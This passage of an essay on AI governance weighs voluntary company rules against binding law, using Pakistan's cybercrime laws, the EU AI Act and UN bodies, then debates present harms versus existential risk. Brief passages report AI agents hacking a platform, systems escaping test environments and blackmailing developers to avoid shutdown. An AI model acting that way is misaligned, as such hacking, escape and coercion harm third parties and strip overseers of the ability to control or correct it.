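Companies can act quickly, and they know their systems best. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* grants that self-regulation can be more agile and creative than government. Korbak and colleagues, who have good reason to distrust a company's goodwill, write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". A law written for today's image generators may take effect after everyone has stopped using them.

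Voluntary rules can also become law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describes how companies try out a practice, it becomes the industry norm, and legislators then make it compulsory. Even without a statute, a court may treat the norm as the standard of care, so a company that ignores it can lose a negligence case. Mandates can fail in court. An essay in Tech Policy Press on the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 cites a Maryland law on disclosing political adverts, which a US court struck down because it compelled platforms to speak. The essay argues that a law forcing AI companies to open their models could be struck down too.

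These are good arguments for letting companies set rules first, but they don't show that companies should have final authority. Wildeford's cycle ends in legislation. The negligence route helps people who can afford to sue, probably in an American court, and few of the women who call Dad's helpline could do that. The Schwartz Reisman Institute adds that companies may export their own values to places with few alternatives to their products.

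The harder objection for Dad to answer is that when a government threatens its own people, a company that voluntarily applies human rights standards may protect them better than the law does. During the 2022 protests in Iran, her own Board persuaded Meta to allow a slogan against the country's supreme leader, and Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% in the accounts and groups measured. Iranian law would not have protected those posts.

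### When the binding law is the problem

Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act of 2016 provides some of the binding protection Dad calls for. Under section 21, anyone who circulates a sexually explicit picture with another person's face added can go to prison for up to five years. A victim can report the picture to an investigator regardless of Meta's rules, although the section may not cover one that is only suggestive. But the same Act lets the telecoms regulator block material in the interest of the "glory of Islam", national security, public order or morality. Dad fought the bill over its surveillance powers, even though her clients needed a law against online abuse.

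Amendments in January 2025 went further by making it a crime to spread information that a person knows, or has reason to believe, is false and likely to cause fear, panic or unrest. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of up to two million rupees, or both. A new social media regulator can order platforms to remove content, including "aspersions" against judges, the armed forces and members of parliament. The federal government appoints the regulator's chair and the tribunal that hears cases, and appeals from the tribunal go to the Supreme Court. Dad's opposition to the 2016 bill is the best documented, but the same objection applies to the amendments.

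The amendments are binding, but they do badly on the three-part test. A reporter covering a bombing cannot tell in advance which early details will turn out to be false, or whether an official will decide that they caused panic. A law can legitimately aim to prevent disorder, but not to shield generals from criticism. It is also hard to argue that prison is necessary when a correction would often be enough. Dad's demand therefore can't be only that the law be binding. A law against sexualised AI impersonation would also need a narrow definition, a regulator that ministers cannot direct and a quick appeal to an independent court. Without these safeguards, a government could use its power to remove fakes to take down a genuine video of a policeman beating someone.

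Ullah and Sohail (2025), writing in a Pakistani law journal, object that most countries still rely on voluntary codes, which leaves major gaps in accountability. They are right about the gaps, but Pakistan's recent history shows that a government can fill them badly. A Just Security essay by another founding member of the Board instead proposes a "third way" of oversight boards, watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils, independent of both states and companies. Such bodies could expose abuse by either, but they could not order compensation, so they would complement a court rather than replace one.

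### Laws that reach foreign companies

Even a well-drafted Pakistani law would be hard to enforce because the companies are based abroad. If a company has no local office to fine, the government can still block its service, as Pakistan did with X from February 2024 until May 2025, but blocking also hurts ordinary users.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not solve this problem. States that join must address the risks from private companies' AI, but each can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to companies directly or take other suitable measures. States must also make remedies available for human rights violations, but the convention creates no court where an individual could sue a developer. Nor does it require states to cover national security activities, which include some of governments' most worrying surveillance. Pakistan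 took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation once the treaty is in force.

The EU's AI Act is stronger. It applies to any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Fines for the worst breaches can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act has been taking effect in stages, and new parts came into force at the start of August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, reports that EU institutions took steps to weaken the Act's safeguards after adopting it.

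The EU AI Act supports Dad's case by showing that binding rules can reach a foreign developer if the market is rich enough. The EU can threaten a fine that Pakistan can't, because no large AI company wants to lose the European market. But the Act covers affected people only if they are in the EU. A woman in Lahore would benefit only if a company changed its product everywhere to satisfy European regulators, and the company could instead limit the safer version to users in Europe.

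### What the UN body proposed

A global agreement could fill that gap, and Dad sat on the UN advisory body that might have proposed one. The body's interim report of December 2023 left open the possibility of binding global norms. The report made human rights a guiding principle, but two civil society groups, Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), criticised it for listing existing international institutions as models without assessing how well they would protect those rights.

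The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), based AI governance on the UN Charter and international human rights law, as Dad wanted. It recommended an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. None of these would bind companies or give individuals a remedy. The body considered an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but decided not to recommend one yet and suggested that states might need it if the risks grew.

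The report therefore falls well short of this argument's conclusion. It's a consensus text by 39 people, including some from technology companies, and Dad does not seem to have published a dissent. She may have thought a panel and a dialogue were the most that governments would accept, or she may be less committed to a treaty than the 2022 report was, but the public record doesn't show which.

States have since set up the panel and the dialogue. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the Latin American group Derechos Digitales (2026) asked for mandatory transparency, independent oversight and human rights impact assessments throughout an AI system's life. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) argued in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the developers of the most consequential systems have responsibilities that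 "voluntary self-regulation alone cannot discharge". Participants can raise such demands at the Dialogue, but it has no power to make them law.

The UN's human rights bodies have also moved slowly. Shany writes that hopes of them holding technology companies to account "remain largely unmet". *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, from the Institute for Ethics in AI, reports that the Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights on 6 October 2026. The resolution passed without a vote, perhaps because the Council's resolutions are not binding.

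## Present harms, existential risk and other accounts of AI's dangers

What binding rules should cover depends on which dangers lawmakers take seriously. Dad has signed one public text on that question, the open letter of 8 May 2023 from 16 women and non-binary experts of the global majority.

The signatories were answering Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who had left Google a week earlier to speak openly about its dangers. Hinton told CNN he had suddenly realised that "these things are getting smarter than us", according to Korn. The interviewer asked about Timnit Gebru, a researcher who later signed the letter. Google had fired her in 2020 for refusing to withdraw a paper on how AI harms marginalised people, according to Fast Company Middle East. Hinton replied that such concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI taking over, West Hawaii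 Today (2023) reported. He added that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, though Gebru had lost her job for voicing hers while at Google. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google also forced out, was upset that Hinton had stayed silent about Gebru while he had power there, according to Fortune (2023).

In Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023), the signatories complain mainly about who gets heard. They write that technology CEOs and their publicity departments have long defined media coverage of technology's risks, but they don't test this claim by counting who appears in the news. Some opportunities to be heard have opened since then. The UN appointed Dad to its advisory body five months after the letter, and the journalist Maria Ressa now co-chairs its scientific panel on AI with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Danish (2026), in *Engaging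 the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*. The letter had linked to an article about Ressa's work.

The signatories also say that others treat their concerns as negligible because they discuss "real and present danger and not science fiction". They argue that for marginalised people technology "has always posed an existential threat". Their examples are refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border management, and people who lose vital financial services because of biased software.

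The signatories are arguing about who sets priorities. "Science fiction" is a jibe, and they give no reason to think Hinton is wrong about the technology. None of this affects how likely human extinction is. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar point more carefully, saying that existential risks "should not be downplayed entirely" but that it is fair to question whether they are the most important ones.

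### Two meanings of "existential"

Hinton was talking about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The signatories use "existential" to mean a threat to the survival of a person or group, or to something they need in order to live. A refugee turned away by a biased system may die as a result. Losing a bank account is rarely fatal, so that example stretches the word. Dad's own field has clearer examples. South Asia Times' *Deepfake Videos Target Women Leaders in Pakistan* reports that hundreds of women die in "honour" killings every year, often at the hands of their families. Few of those deaths can have involved AI, but a sexual deepfake could put a woman at risk of being killed this way.

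An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that a society's exposure and vulnerability help determine what counts as an existential risk. On that view, the same system could pose an existential risk in one country but be only a minor problem in another.

Hinton and the signatories could both be right, because he uses the word for a threat to everybody and they use it for threats to particular people. The two threats also involve different parts of human rights law. When particular people are harmed, a court can order a remedy, such as making a border agency reconsider a claim or a company compensate a woman for a fake picture. Nobody can provide a remedy after extinction, so the law would have to work entirely through the state's duty to protect people beforehand. That duty applies because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to life,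 and a state that ignored a serious risk to everyone's life would be failing to protect it. Dad's framework can therefore cover extinction risk, whether or not she wants to use it that way.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. It describes ways this could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

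### Does one fear crowd out the other?

Some rights groups go further than the letter. Access Now, a digital rights organisation where one of the letter's signatories worked, criticises organisations close to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good. *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* argues that these organisations distract from real harms and that fear of risks that "will never materialize" is draining regulators' energy. Access Now does not measure how much energy is lost or explain why the risks will never materialize. It also complains that the EU's AI Act exempts police and migration authorities from transparency requirements. Those exemptions seem to come more from governments protecting their own powers than from people worried about extinction.

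In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent.

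The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
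|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some effects by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction claim. It narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

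The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates its case in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi questioned members of the public in two rich countries, while the signatories were complaining about journalists and policymakers. People can worry about two things at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space, legislatures have limited time and foundations have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention as open questions.

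Some critics say that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms by feeding hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests more simply that ChatGPT brought in the investment, which then made people more worried. Better data on money would not settle the matter alone, because someone would also need to show that particular grants or bills on present harms lost out to work on extinction.

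Campaigners who warn that AI could cause human extinction may even need Dad's kind of evidence. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, than when they hear about extinction.

### The case for putting catastrophe first

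Imagining the Digital Future's essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity dies out. Rights need living people to hold them, and extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability to outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI. Taken literally, a 5% chance of killing eight billion people is 400 million deaths on average, a far greater harm than the deepfake abuse reported to Dad's helpline.

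Access Now calls this way of thinking "radically utilitarian" and says it is at odds with human rights. The objection is partly right, because rights exist partly to stop a large total from overriding one person's claim. But the argument does not depend on adding up harm across people. A 5% chance of being killed is serious for each person, including every woman who calls the helpline. The case for removing deepfakes quickly also rests on how severe the harm is, not how common it is, and it is hard to accept that reasoning for deepfakes but reject it for a much larger disaster.

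Events have also made the "science fiction" label harder to defend. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked an open-source platform in an attack now known as the Hugging Face incident, according to Citizen Digital's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and other companies have reported similar incidents during agent tests, according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. These incidents are far less serious than extinction, but they show that leading developers already struggle to contain their systems. Also in July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

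The argument fails if it depends on the worst danger being the only one worth working on. Preventing human extinction would not help a woman whose brother kills her next week, and closing a helpline in Pakistan would not make an AI laboratory in California any safer.

### Where the two camps meet

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, now worries about both AI's present harms and its existential risk. When an interviewer asked him in February 2026 about AI's biggest human rights risks, he named inequity, bias and discrimination (Sharma, 2026, *AI must be based on inclusivity, accountability and global standards*). He also compared AI to Frankenstein's monster, which suggests he was already thinking about losing control of it. He was blunter on 7 September in *HRC63* (Türk, 2026), his opening speech to that session of the Human Rights Council, where he shared the concern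 of industry insiders that advanced AI "could pose an existential risk to humanity". He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, is too powerful.

Türk asked the countries that host AI companies or supply them to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification. He also complained that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI, which is close to what Dad and the other signatories wrote in 2023. In this one speech, the fear of extinction did not keep him from also discussing AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment.

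Ressa had announced a similar demand at the UN in September 2025, according to the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). The call asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that can impose severe penalties and an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. These proposals are closer to binding rules than anything Dad's UN advisory body recommended. Hinton, former UN human rights chief Mary Robinson and Kate Crawford all signed the call. Crawford co-wrote the 2016 article that Hoes and Gilardi cite for the worry that misguided fears about AI divert resources.

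The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* is about a separate statement against superintelligence. It likewise mentions the loss of civil liberties and dignity alongside extinction.

Even if the two camps agree on enforcement, they must still choose what to enforce. The organisers' examples of red lines include AI that copies itself without permission, mass surveillance and child sexual abuse material. None would cover fake sexual pictures of adult women, though the organisers say they do not endorse any particular list. A ban on sexualised AI impersonation would not stop an AI agent from escaping its test environment. The two camps could share inspectors and courts, but they would need separate rules.

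Neither Dad nor the Digital Rights Foundation is named on the call's main page or in Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, but Jimena Viveros, who served with Dad on the UN advisory body, is. Dad may disagree with the call, or she may not have been asked to sign. She does not seem to have commented publicly on extinction risk since the 2023 letter, so it is unclear how likely she thinks extinction is or whether this year's incidents have changed her view.

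### Dependence and development

Other people who speak for the global majority see AI mainly as a question of economic dependence, rather than of rights or catastrophe. Carme Artigas Brugal, who co-chaired the UN advisory body, called the exclusion of the Global South from global decisions on AI "a new way of techno-colonialism", according to The National's *How AI bias is impacting the Global South* (2024). In Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025), the philanthropist Vilas Dhar warns of "a quiet erosion of political and economic autonomy". Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, points out that governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America increasingly buy AI built mainly for Western settings and rely on large technology companies' computing infrastructure. The 2022 working-group report contains much the same complaint.

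Enforcing rights would not end this dependence. A foreign AI service could treat every Pakistani user fairly and still take all its profits abroad. Local ownership would not protect rights, since a Pakistani company's image generator could make fake nude images of women as easily as an American one. People who worry mainly about dependence therefore give computing power, data and training priority over courts.

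The development-first view is more hopeful. When António Guterres announced the UN advisory body, he said AI could let developing economies leapfrog outdated technologies and bring services to the people who need them most, as Dawn reported. Payal Arora, a professor at Utrecht University, makes a similar case in D+C's *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*. People who hold this view may fear that regulation will delay these benefits.

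Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, reply that safety makes lasting development possible. They cite a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4% of its annual GDP, and a nuclear plant in the Philippines that cost over $2 billion and never operated. They also credit strong security with helping Kenyans trust M-PESA, a mobile payment service. These cases show that carelessness can be expensive and that trust helps people adopt a technology, but they don't show that any particular AI rule would save more than it costs.

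Dad's approach has to address that drawback too. Suppose Pakistan required a foreign company to assess the social impact of a medical chatbot before launch, as the 2022 working group wanted. The company might delay the launch by months, or decide that the Pakistani market was not worth the effort. Health is itself a human right, so a rights-based regulator would have to consider the patients who went without the chatbot as well as those it might harm.
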